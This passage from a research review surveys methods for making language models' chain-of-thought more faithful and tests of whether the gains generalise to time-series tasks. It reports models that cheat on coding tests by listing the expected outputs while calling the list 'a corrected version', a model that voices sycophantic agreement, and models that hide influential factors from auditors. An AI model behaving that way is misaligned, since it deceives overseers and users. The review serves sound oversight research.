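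| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87 | 86 |

The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point loss on GSM8K looks real, since the two error ranges don't overlap.

These scores come from the same replacement procedure that produced the training data, so an increase is unsurprising. A better test cuts the trace short instead of replacing facts, which is close to what Ley and colleagues measured. By that measure too, all three models improved on all three test sets, a broader gain than anyone achieved in 2024. On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen3-8B went from 3.47 to 4.66.

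However, the size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison model was fine-tuned on answers, which can itself change how much a model depends on its traces. Lobo and colleagues found that such fine-tuning lowered dependence in Llama-3-8B, while Ley and colleagues' score for the same model rose. A comparison with the untrained models would show how much of the difference *LIFT* produced.

The wording of a reasoning trace can reveal little about whether the answer depends on it, as one published example shows. The original Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. It wrote that the music is upbeat and funerals are somber, and answered correctly. Replacing any of its reasoning steps had no effect on the answer. After training, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning, but replacing a step made the original answer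 about 20 times less likely.

That is an improvement only for some purposes. The question already said that funerals are somber and don't usually involve dancing, so a careful reasoner would notice the irrelevant fact and stick to the right answer. *LIFT* discards altered traces with scores below 0.5, in which the model typically ignores the replaced step or corrects itself, so training leaves out the examples that would teach a model to catch a false statement. *LIFT* also doesn't check whether the steps the model writes on its own are true. Greater dependence on those steps is valuable if they are true, but if a model misreads a heart rate, greater dependence makes the error more likely to affect the answer.

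### Limiting the direct path from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) keeps the reward unchanged and changes how the model learns from it. The paper describes a response as a prompt $P$, a trace $C$ and an answer $A$. Information about the answer should flow from $P$ through $C$ to $A$. A shortcut directly from $P$ to $A$ makes the trace unnecessary.

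A language model has such a shortcut because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, including those of the question. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of making the shortcut less useful during training with GRPO. In all four, the model still writes responses and receives rewards as usual.

| Method | What changes when the model learns from a response |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't draw on the prompt's tokens. |
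| Gradient mask | They can, but training doesn't strengthen those links. |
| CoT Gradient | Only the positions inside the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. |
| FACT | Training disturbs the prompt's internal representation in a harmful direction, and the model has to cope. |

None of these fully removes the shortcut. The hidden states of the trace's tokens also depend on the prompt and can contain information that the words don't express, as they did in Ananthula and Kumarappan's selection-sort example. An answer that draws only on positions in the trace may therefore still depend little on its text.

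Jia and colleagues therefore also tested the text. They trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic problems with a hint, a number that "a Stanford professor guessed", which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the hint's number either in the prompt or in the trace and compared how far each change shifted the answer. If $D_C$ is the shift from changing the trace and $D_P$ the shift from changing the prompt, their measure is

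$$\frac{D_C - D_P}{D_C + D_P}.$$

Shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 give a value of 0.5. A negative value means the prompt matters more. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the measure became increasingly negative. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks, while FACT helped less consistently.

Most methods ended with an overall accuracy near 75%, about what a model would get by always copying the hint. CoT Gradient did substantially better than the others when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have reduced the copying as well as exposing it.

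All four methods also made traces more likely to mention the hint, but that result is weaker than it sounds because Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the hint's number appeared in the trace. Most hints were right, so a model that did the arithmetic without using the hint and wrote down the result would usually count as mentioning it.

#### Visible cheating with a false description

In another experiment, Gemma3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on tests that the models could see, so the models could cheat by listing the test inputs and expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Under every method, the models soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 4-billion-parameter models passed only about 32% of the hidden ones.

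The traces almost never revealed the cheating after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the gradient mask did not improve this. Update mask, FACT and especially CoT Gradient made the list of test cases appear in the trace much more often, but they did not stop the cheating.

In one published example, all four of the models shown listed the eight visible test cases in their answers, although the prompt had told them not to. The ordinary model's trace described a problem with empty lists and a sensible repair, but its answer didn't contain the repair. The other three traces did contain the list of test cases, but falsely introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. A monitor could catch these three models by reading the code in the trace, but would be misled by trusting the sentences around it. Their answers were easier to trace back to the reasoning than the ordinary model's, but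 their accounts of what they were doing were no more honest.

Jia and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy without hints, and both versions followed wrong hints about equally often. As training went on, the ordinary model's traces acknowledged the hints it followed less and less often, while the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady with CoT Gradient. The two masks use too much computation and memory to run at this scale.

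The results of this hint test are fairly convincing because training included neither the test nor any reward for disclosure. Jia and colleagues' main internal measures are closer to the training method. These measures capture how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt's tokens and in the trace's tokens. Three of the four methods act on the same links or gradients, so we should expect some improvement on these measures.

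The internal measures also need careful interpretation because they can rank models differently. Jia and colleagues checked them on Qwen3-8B, which acknowledged hints 89.4% of the time, and a distilled DeepSeek model, which did so 54.3% of the time. The sensitivity measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but a measure of how much the answer changes without the reasoning trace ranked the DeepSeek model higher.

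### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A trace should also help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses this as the training signal. A second language model, the simulator, reads a question with the first model's trace and answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. The trace passes if the prediction is right.

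For example, the earlier heart recording has 20 beats in ten seconds, and its file also carries a label of 120 beats a minute. The model answers "fast". If someone changes the label to 72 but leaves the recording alone, the model will switch to "not fast" if it had copied the label and keep its answer if it had counted the beats.

| How the model really works | What its trace cites | Simulator's prediction | Model's new answer | Does the trace pass? |
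|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the label | "The label gives 120" | Not fast | Not fast | Yes |
| Copies the label | "There are 20 beats in ten seconds" | Fast | Not fast | No |
| Counts the beats | "There are 20 beats in ten seconds" | Fast | Fast | Yes |
| Counts the beats | "The label gives 120" | Not fast | Fast | No |

Every statement cited in the table is true of the original file, so evidence accuracy would be 100% in all four rows. Only the prediction shows which traces identify the feature that decided the answer. The test also does not measure whether that feature was a good one to use, so a model that copies labels passes as long as the copying is stated in its trace.

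Hase and Potts mostly changed questions by removing a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a trace fails, the original model tries up to ten times to rewrite it so that the simulator predicts correctly. If $x$ is the question, $r^+$ and $y^+$ a passing trace and its answer, and $r^-$ and $y^-$ a failing pair, training minimises

$$L = -R\,\ln P(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - 0.4\,R\,\ln\big(1 - P(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big).$$

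The first term makes passing traces more likely and the second makes failing ones less likely. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 when reading the trace changed whether the simulator's prediction was correct.

#### Large gains on cues, small ones elsewhere

Hase and Potts scored the results by multiplying the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly does not flag, then taking the square root. A simulator that catches half of the influenced answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 67\%$. This prevents a model from scoring well by attributing every answer to a cue.

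For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. The simulator's score without the trace hardly changed, so the improvement came from the traces. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points, which Hase and Potts expect adding a reward for correct answers would prevent.

Asking a model to be open was less effective than training it. Explaining the test to Qwen3-235B in its prompt raised its score on general-knowledge questions by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Size alone didn't help either, since Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% before training on cues that the training would not include. After training, the smaller model scored 61% on those cues and the larger one 70%.

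In one question, the user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and added that the answer was probably "no". Before training, the model's trace mentioned the user's opinion and described the act as minor, but didn't disclose that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the trace described the act as inconsiderate and morally unacceptable, then added: "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model answered "no" both times. It was as sycophantic after training as before, but the sycophancy was now visible in its trace.

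There are other ways to get models to mention cues. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Zaman and Srivastava found that models also mention cues much more often when given more computation to answer, which supports their view that many traces are merely incomplete. Longer traces don't explain Hase and Potts's gains, though, since their traces averaged 137 words before training and 133 after. Reinforcement learning without rewritten traces increased the average to 187 words but scored about 67% on new cues, compared with 81% for Hase and Potts's method.

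The method had much less effect on more varied changes. In a separate experiment, a language model wrote related questions, for example by swapping "most" for "least" or replacing one substance with another. On two of the datasets, the trace's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. Predictions improved on two others only because the model's answers became more consistent, and didn't improve on general-knowledge questions. Training on cues also didn't help with these questions. For changes that a model can't anticipate, the gains are about as modest as those of 2024.

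A small change to the cues can remove most of the training's benefit. A comment marking an option as incorrect changed Qwen3-235B's answer almost as often as a comment in favour of an option. Training raised the score from 34% to 72% for favourable cues, but only from 53% to 57% for unfavourable ones.

In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the changed question, so the model had to say in advance how it would react. The model ended up guessing which of the cues to discuss. This suggests that varied questions are hard because the model doesn't know which change is coming and a trace can't cover every possible one.

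This method might work better on tasks with computed features, because the features form a known list. For a sleep recording, a program could reduce the delta power and check whether the simulator predicts the model's new answer after reading the reasoning trace. A separate check could compare the stated delta level with the recording before and after the change. Together, these checks would test whether the cited evidence is both true and used, which Hase and Potts's reward doesn't do.

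Their main experiments use the training signal as the test, with new questions and, in some runs, new cues. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* has the same overlap, since it turns existing faithfulness tests into rewards. These tests insert random words or a user's opinion into the prompt, and training rewards the model for disclosing their influence. Because the model has trained on the test, its score is weaker evidence about other kinds of explanation.

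### Starting from the facts in the problem

*FoCus* (2025) fine-tunes models on traces that list the conditions stated in a problem and base the reasoning on them. For the earlier manatee problem, such a trace might start by stating that each manatee has 18 ilea and that each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea. A later step could refer to both conditions when it calculates 21 manatees per marsh.

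On four reasoning benchmarks, average faithfulness improved by up to 23% for a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, 31% for Nemotron-7B and 29% for Qwen3-8B. The comparison included the original models and versions with carefully written prompts.

Listing the conditions makes a trace easier to check, because a program or a person can compare each one with the problem. But as with all supervised fine-tuning on traces, the model can still get its answer from the question without using the trace.

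Intervention tests have the opposite weakness. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues point out in *NSF-CoT* that these tests often check only whether changing the trace changes the answer, not whether the evidence supports the steps. Their method uses formal verification to check each step of an answer about a given text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise treats dependence as only one of several conditions that a faithful trace has to meet. Another is that it must identify all the factors that influenced the answer, including any that appear only in the question.

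### How the choice of check changes what a model reports

Checking every factor takes many extra runs of a model, so in practice an auditor can check only some factors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that the way an auditor chooses which factors to check can reward a model for hiding the factors it used.

In their setup, a model answers a question and then rates how much each factor in the input influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. In one example, about a hiring decision, the factors include the candidates' identities, their punctuality and the job requirements. To check a factor, an auditor changes it several times and counts how often the answer changes. If the model rated factor $j$ at $p_j$ and the answer changed in a share $\hat{D}_j$ of the trials, the penalty is $(p_j - \hat{D}_j)^2$.

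If an auditor checks only the factors that a model calls important, the model can avoid a penalty by reporting that a factor has no effect. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor runs three trials. A model that correctly reports 0.5 receives an average penalty of $0.5 \times 0.5 / 3 \approx 0.083$ whenever the auditor checks, because three trials can't produce a rate of exactly one half. If the model reports zero, the auditor never checks that factor and the penalty is zero.

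If the auditor chooses factors without regard to the report, a model no longer benefits from hiding. A model that reports zero then receives an average penalty of $0.25 + 0.083 \approx 0.33$ per check, four times that of an honest model.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reporting strategy for 4,000 cases, using influences measured in five language models. When the chance of a check rose with reported importance, the best strategy was to report 36.9% of the factors as zero although they mattered. With a bonus added for each reported factor, the best strategy was to exaggerate instead, rating irrelevant factors at around 0.39. When the chance of a check did not depend on the report, honest reporting was always best. Reserving 10% of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report restored about 98% of honest reporting without adding checks.

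The five real models followed these incentives when given the expected payoff of each possible report. They nearly always hid factors under the first rule and reported truthfully under the rule that ignored their reports. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule, so the experiments don't show that current models work out such strategies for themselves. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train any models on these scores. Reinforcement learning could find the same strategy without the model working it out, because it strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

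The same problem can affect training on checkable reasoning. If a reward penalises only the false statements a model makes, the model can satisfy it most easily by saying less. *LIFT* has a related gap: it replaces only steps that appear in the trace, so it never tests a factor that the trace leaves out. Hase and Potts avoid this in their experiments with cues by removing the cue whether or not the trace mentions it, so they can detect its influence even when the trace omits it.

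## Whether the gains carry over to unseen tasks

Researchers use "unseen" to mean at least five different things. Suppose a model has learned to state the heart rate and say whether it is fast (above 100 beats a minute), using ten-second heart recordings from one hospital. For each meaning, the table gives an invented test and one way the model could answer correctly while citing false evidence.

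| What is new | Test | How a right answer can come with false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The example | Another patient at the same hospital | The model recognises a fast rhythm and writes "120", a typical value. The rate is 135. |
| The dataset | Recordings from another hospital | The new equipment samples the signal at a different speed, and the model reads a rate of 180 as 150. |
| The difficulty | A ten-minute recording | The model loses count after a minute and makes up a total, but the rate is plainly fast. |
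| The combination | Whether the rate is fast while the rhythm is irregular, after training on rate and rhythm separately | The model gives the rate of the whole recording as the rate of the irregular part. Both are above 100. |
| The task | Whether the patient is asleep | The model guesses "awake", the commoner answer, and cites a burst of movement that isn't in the signal. |

Conversely, a model might count heartbeats perfectly but be unable to infer what a heart rate implies about sleep. A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next, so accuracy and evidence accuracy need separate measurements at each level.

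Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is an especially poor measure of whether a model's evidence is true, because a guess is right half the time. If a model is right whenever its evidence is true and guesses otherwise, an accuracy of 73% means its evidence is true only 46% of the time.

BrainCoT's tests mostly used new datasets for familiar tasks, and the longer iGSM problems were harder versions of a familiar task. Studies of time series (measurements taken at successive times) cover all five levels, but they nearly always assess only the answers.

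### New series and new datasets

The exception is a small study at the easiest level, *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (Boileau, Helluy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated 200 artificial series that fluctuate around a mean and had a large model from Mistral AI describe each one's trend, noise level, and rough positions of the highest and lowest points. They also computed these features and used them to correct contradictory descriptions of the high and low points. They then fine-tuned two small Qwen models on 180 of the series and compared the models' descriptions of the other 20 with the computed features.

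Both models scored 1.0 for trend, 0.95 for the high and low points, and 0.8 for noise, on a scale that counts a contradiction as 0 and a neutral statement as 0.5. Before training, the larger model scored 0.8, 0.475 and 0.475, though in a different question format. This is direct evidence that a small model can learn to describe new series truthfully, but the test used only 20 series, which came from the same generator as the training series.

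*Eliciting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Time Series Analysis Using Reinforcement Learning* (Parker, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, COUNTS, that was trained by reinforcement learning to classify time series from 96 datasets. It then classified series from 32 other datasets after being shown four to ten labelled examples of each class. Its average accuracy on those 32 datasets was 60.1%, compared with 53.5% before reinforcement learning.

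The earlier version was not trained on any of these datasets, so part of the gain may come from learning how this kind of test works. A comparison with a supervised model trained on the same 96 datasets would have shown how much reinforcement learning itself contributed. Parker and colleagues did not check the model's statements about the series.

### TimeThink: questions with known reasoning chains

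The most detailed study of new combinations is *TIMETHINK*, by Regmi, Pillai and colleagues (2026). They wrote a program that generates artificial series, questions about them, and the reasoning that leads to each answer.

Nine operations read a fact directly from a series: its mean, standard deviation, a percentile, an extreme value, the position of an extreme, events (such as spikes), trend segments, the period, or the overall trend. Nine others combine facts, for example by counting, comparing or ranking them. To answer "Is the first half higher on average than the second?", the program computes the two means and compares them. The trace might then state that the means are 8.0 and 7.5 (invented values), so the first half is higher.

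Regmi and colleagues added a time-series encoder to Qwen3-8B and trained the model in two stages. They first trained it to reproduce 90,000 reasoning traces and answers for series of up to 256 time steps. For 7,500 of these examples, a language model had made the question more complex but kept the reasoning. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on a pool of 110,000 questions, with series of up to 768 steps.

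The reward gave up to one point for the format and up to one point for the answer. Yes-or-no and category answers had to match exactly, while numbers and lists could earn partial credit. Nothing in the reward checked whether the facts in the trace were true.

Regmi and colleagues divided the combinations of operations into three groups:

- **Demonstrated** (36 combinations): the model saw worked traces in the first stage and practised the questions in the second.
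- **Rewarded only** (32): the model saw no traces, but practised the questions in the second stage.
- **Held out** (34): the model saw these only in the test.

The table gives scores in percent. The coding agent is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that received the raw numbers and could run Python.

| Model | Single facts | Demonstrated | Rewarded only | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | – | 57.3 | 51.5 | Slightly below 53.3 |
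| Trained on traces | 62.1 | 69.6 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 62.9 |
| Coding agent | 83.7 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 72.3 |

Training on traces added 12.3 points on the combinations demonstrated in the traces, but only 1.7 on the rewarded-only combinations and very little on the held-out ones. An ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model, given the numbers as text and no special training, scored 59.3% on the rewarded-only questions, higher than the model trained on traces. The program computed the facts in these traces, so this is fairly strong evidence that true traces alone do not teach a model to recombine what they contain.

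Reinforcement learning added 20.1 points on the rewarded-only questions and 9.6 on the held-out ones. The coding agent did even better on the held-out questions. When a question has a simple formula, running the calculation is more reliable than training a model to imitate it.

#### How much reinforcement learning itself added

Training had covered 36 combinations by the end of the first stage and 68 by the end of the second, so the model's improvement on held-out questions might come from the wider variety. To test this, Regmi and colleagues took the model trained on traces and trained it further on 10,000 rewarded-only questions, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, they sampled 32 responses to each question and used those that earned the maximum reward.

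| Training | Single facts | Demonstrated | Rewarded only | Held out | SenTSR-Bench | MCQ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 62.1 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Plus fine-tuning on its own best responses | 61.1 | 68.1 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 36.2 | 45.8 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 49.0 |

On held-out combinations, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by 3.5 points using the same questions, much less than the 9.6 points in the main comparison. The last two columns show results on outside benchmarks with new tasks. SenTSR-Bench has questions about what happened in sensor data, why, and how to fix it, and MCQ2 has hypothetical questions about pairs of series. Fine-tuning did slightly better on SenTSR-Bench and reinforcement learning on MCQ2.

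In another comparison, adding 110,000 supervised examples to the answer-only model raised its SenTSR-Bench score by 2.8 points and lowered its MCQ2 score by 8.0. Adding 10,000 reinforcement-learning examples to the trace-trained model raised its SenTSR-Bench score by 8.1 points and its MCQ2 score by 5.7. Regmi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs far less data than supervised training. But the two models started from different training, and the table shows that 10,000 supervised examples also produced a large gain on SenTSR-Bench when the model had already been trained on traces.

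#### Better facts or better combining

A model can improve on a combination of facts by reading the facts more accurately or by combining them better. Regmi and colleagues compared the average gain on the facts with the average gain on the combinations built from them. For demonstrated combinations, the gain was 11 points on the facts and 4 on the combinations. For combinations that were only rewarded, it was 10 points on the facts and 18 on the combinations, and for held-out combinations, it was 11 on the facts and 9 on the combinations.

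They argue that more accurate facts alone could not improve the answers by more than the facts themselves improved, so the rewarded-only result shows that the model learned to combine facts. But answers can improve by more than the facts do. If a question needs two facts and the chance of getting each one right rises from 70% to 80%, the chance of getting both right rises from 49% to 64%, a gain of 15 points. Still, some gains are too large for this explanation. The model's score for giving the duration of the trend segment at a given point rose from 24% to 86%, while its score for listing segments rose only from 34% to 40%.

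By Regmi and colleagues' own rule, the 9-point gain on held-out combinations doesn't show that the combining skill transfers, because the facts improved more than the answers did, though they also take the gain as a sign of transfer. Results on individual questions are better evidence. The model's accuracy at saying whether the highest point of a series comes before the lowest rose from 49% to 72%, while its accuracy at locating such points rose only from 77% to 85%. Scores rose on 28 of the 34 held-out combinations, fell on five and stayed the same on one.

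Three of those 34 combinations don't seem to be new. One question, about how many series have a higher mean in their second half, appears word for word in the rewarded-only list. It seems to have the largest held-out gain, from 39% to 76%. The other two, which compare the largest event with half the range of the series and with a multiple of its standard deviation, have close matches in the training lists. The average gain is about 9 points with or without these three.

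#### Right answers without the facts behind them

TimeThink's scores for answers and evidence also differed widely. After reinforcement learning, the model named the most common type of trend segment correctly 91% of the time, but scored only 40% when it had to list the segments. A partly wrong list can still give the right answer, so a reader who sees the right answer shouldn't assume that the segments in the trace are right.

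A held-out question gives a more extreme case. The model had to say what fraction of a series' 16-step blocks have a mean above the overall mean. It scored 70%, although it scored only 14% when asked for the block means. Partial credit may explain much of this. If the true number is $e$ and the model answers $\hat{e}$, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{e} - e|}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the length of the series for questions about position, and otherwise the larger of $|e|$ and 1. For a fraction, $s$ is therefore 1. A model that always answered "one half" would score at least 50% on every such question, and 90% when the true fraction was 0.4. It would not need to compute a single mean.

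#### Answer types, length and rewards

The effect of traces depended on the type of answer. On questions about which series behave alike, the score was 39.7% with answer-only training, 65.2% with traces and 66.3% after reinforcement learning. On numerical questions, the score fell from 55.4% with answer-only training to 47.2% with traces, then rose to 59.2% after reinforcement learning. Regmi and colleagues suspect that writing out many steps creates more chances for numerical error, which reinforcement learning then corrects. For free descriptions of a series, which a language model scored, the score rose from 54.2% with answer-only training to 58.7% with traces and 70.8% after reinforcement learning.

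On series of 769 to 1,536 steps, longer than any in training, the model with reinforcement learning did best on every type of question. The model trained only on traces beat the model trained only on answers on demonstrated combinations, but did worse on single facts and rewarded-only combinations. Reinforcement learning also helped slightly more on questions involving many series, adding about 10 points for five or more series and 8 for one.

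Practice raised the score by 18.4 points on a question about the period of a series, where the reward gave partial credit, and by 8.4 points on a question about the number of complete cycles, where the reward required an exact match. Because the questions also differ in content, partial credit may not fully explain the larger gain.

The other comparison, which is more relevant to evidence, involves trend segments. The reward covered only questions about how many segments there were, not where they began and ended. After reinforcement learning, scores on two held-out questions about trends fell by 18.9 and 13.4 points. Regmi and colleagues conclude that developers should reward each basic fact directly. The support for this is mixed, since the score for listing segments fell from 85% to 77% in one set of questions but rose from 34% to 40% in another. It is still plausible that a model could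 keep counting segments correctly while getting worse at listing them.

#### Questions about real data

TimeThink trained its model only on artificial time series. On TSEvol, a set of questions about real data, reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 63.2% to 70.9%. On SenTSR-Bench, the score rose from 26.4%, about what guessing among four options would give, to 35.5% for the fully trained model.

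Most of that gain came from questions about what happened, where accuracy rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. On questions about why it happened, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 29.1%. The step size between scores suggests there were about 110 questions of each type, so the second gain is four more correct answers. The model's improvement at reading patterns seems to carry over to unseen tasks, but there is little sign that it got better at diagnosing causes.

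On MCQ2, the version with 10,000 reinforcement-learning examples scored 49.0% and the fully trained model scored 45.0%, so more training on artificial questions did not help there. TimeOmni-1 scored higher than TimeThink on both benchmarks, with 36.4% and 53.8%. But TimeOmni-1's rationales mostly failed Chen and colleagues' test of grounding in the data, so a higher score on an unfamiliar benchmark does not show that a model cites better evidence.

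### From two series to ten

Another way to test transfer is to keep the comparison the same but increase the number of series. In *Emergent Temporal Reasoning*, Pawlus, Helluy and Vyetrenko trained 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models on pairs of series and tested them on sets of three to ten. They report that the models could still compare series in pairs within these larger sets, and that using both text and plots improved performance.

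Two series form one pair, three form three, and ten form 45. If a model judged each pair correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get every pair right 86% of the time with three series but only 10% of the time with ten. Its score on ten series would therefore be 95% if single pairs were counted and 10% if only complete answers were.

As with OpenTSLM, a larger model wrote the training explanations from the correct answers. This method does not ensure that the trained models' explanations remain true as the number of series grows.

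### VeriTime: rewarding the steps

TimeThink's reward covered only the answer and the format. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also rewarded intermediate steps in *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*. In their method, VeriTime, a model works through six steps: identifying the question's aim, naming the relevant patterns, analysing the important segments, giving a preliminary answer, checking it, and stating a conclusion.

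DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training traces, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. They then extracted labels for the steps. The label for the first step came from DeepSeek-R1's trace. The labels for the second step included both patterns that DeepSeek-R1 had named and patterns that a GPT model had selected from an existing dataset. The fourth and sixth steps had to match the correct answer.

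A response could earn up to 15 points:

| What the reward checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Format and length | Up to 4 |
| The final answer | 5 |
| The answers in steps four and six | Up to 3 |
| The aim of the question, by text similarity to the label | 1 |
| The relevant patterns, by text similarity to the labels | Up to 2 |

This is a much weaker check than recomputing a feature. One published question is whether the values between points 204 and 206 are anomalous, given that a sudden large increase counts as an anomaly. A model could name "sudden increase" as the relevant pattern after reading only the question, whereas recomputing the feature would require comparing the values around point 204. The reward for patterns also counts correct patterns without penalizing wrong ones, so naming more patterns can raise the reward but never lower it.

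Zhou and colleagues did not score the third step, in which the model describes the series, or the self-check in the fifth step. They wanted to give the model room to explore. As a result, the reward does not cover the statements that matter most for evidence accuracy.

Three other language models rated samples of DeepSeek-R1's traces from 1 to 5 to check their quality. The ratings for identifying the aim and the patterns were all above 4.5, and those for logical coherence ranged from 3.9 to 4.7. The check did not involve recomputing values from the series.

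The model first learned from a tenth of the data. It then attempted the artificial questions. The ones it got right were used for further supervised training, and the rest for reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after VeriTime.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | 41.0 | 82.9 | 75.5 | 86.6 |
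| Type of computer, from electricity use | 52.5 | 64.9 | 42.5 | 67.5 |
| Heart rhythm | 23.2 | 25.8 | 15.2 | 30.3 |
| Muscle disorder | 51.1 | 65.0 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
| Whale call or not | 43.3 | 64.9 | 43.1 | 63.6 |
| TimeSeriesExam | 35.7 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| DROP | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.8 | 80.0 |

VeriTime trained on the first five tasks but not on the last two, TimeSeriesExam and DROP. TimeSeriesExam has questions about patterns and causes in artificial time series. DROP has no time series, and its questions require counting or arithmetic based on written passages.

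On the artificial scenarios, supervised training on ordinary answers to the same questions reached 78.3% with Qwen2.5 and 82.2% with Qwen3. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on VeriTime's traces or rewards. Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for TimeSeriesExam and DROP, so it is unclear what carried over to them.

Qwen2.5's 28.6-point gain on DROP is surprisingly large for training on time series, and it put the model ahead of Qwen3, which was stronger before training. A more orderly way of answering could explain this gain. VeriTime did change how the models answered. On TimeSeriesExam, Qwen3's average response shrank from 3,893 tokens to 696.

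Qwen3's accuracy also changed when the researchers reworded the general instructions without changing their meaning. It fell by about 3 to 8 points on six of the seven training tasks and rose by 6 on the other. The gains on TimeSeriesExam, 6 and 9 points, are of similar size.

The step rewards helped on the training tasks. Removing the reward for naming patterns lowered performance by 18.9% on average, and removing the rewards for the answers in steps four and six lowered performance on counting questions by 23.6%. In one comparison, Zhou and colleagues also scored the steps themselves. The fully trained Qwen2.5 model chose the right patterns 65.2% of the time, up from 45.0% after the initial supervised training. They report step scores only for VeriTime's own artificial tasks, and those scores use the same labels as the reward.

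### Does supervised training memorise?

TimeThink's results fit a popular generalisation about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), which comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on tasks whose rules they could change.

In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, using compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows success rates under the new rule, in percent.

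| Task | Starting model | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Performance fell sharply under supervised training, while reinforcement learning produced small gains on the card game. Reinforcement learning also needed some supervised training first to teach the model a stable answer format.

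Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, offer a convincing explanation for much of the collapse. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban moves were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt in one test replaced these words with the numbers 1 to 4, success fell to almost zero.

Lin and colleagues then kept the new prompt but graded the answers by the old rule. The success rate returned to nearly its level on the original task. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed in training. When the researchers gave the moves random names in each training example, the model learned to use the instruction and performed much better with new names.

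Varied prompts fixed the problem with changed instructions, but harder puzzles also required reasoning traces. Models trained only on answers did much worse on larger grids, extra boxes and five-card hands. Adding traces improved these results markedly, and combining them with varied prompts matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks.

The result is encouraging for training on traces, but the traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. Supervised training may therefore have passed on strategies the model learned through reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues kept only the traces that led to correct answers, but their filter did not check individual steps, so the experiment does not show that the traces have to be true.

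TimeThink's first stage may have suffered from the same lack of variety, because most of its questions came from fixed templates. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether more varied questions would have closed the gap on held-out combinations.

Others locate the problem in the training objective. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that ordinary supervised training contains a hidden and harmful reward. If the model gives the target token a probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient is

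$$-\nabla \ln p = -\frac{1}{p}\nabla p.$$

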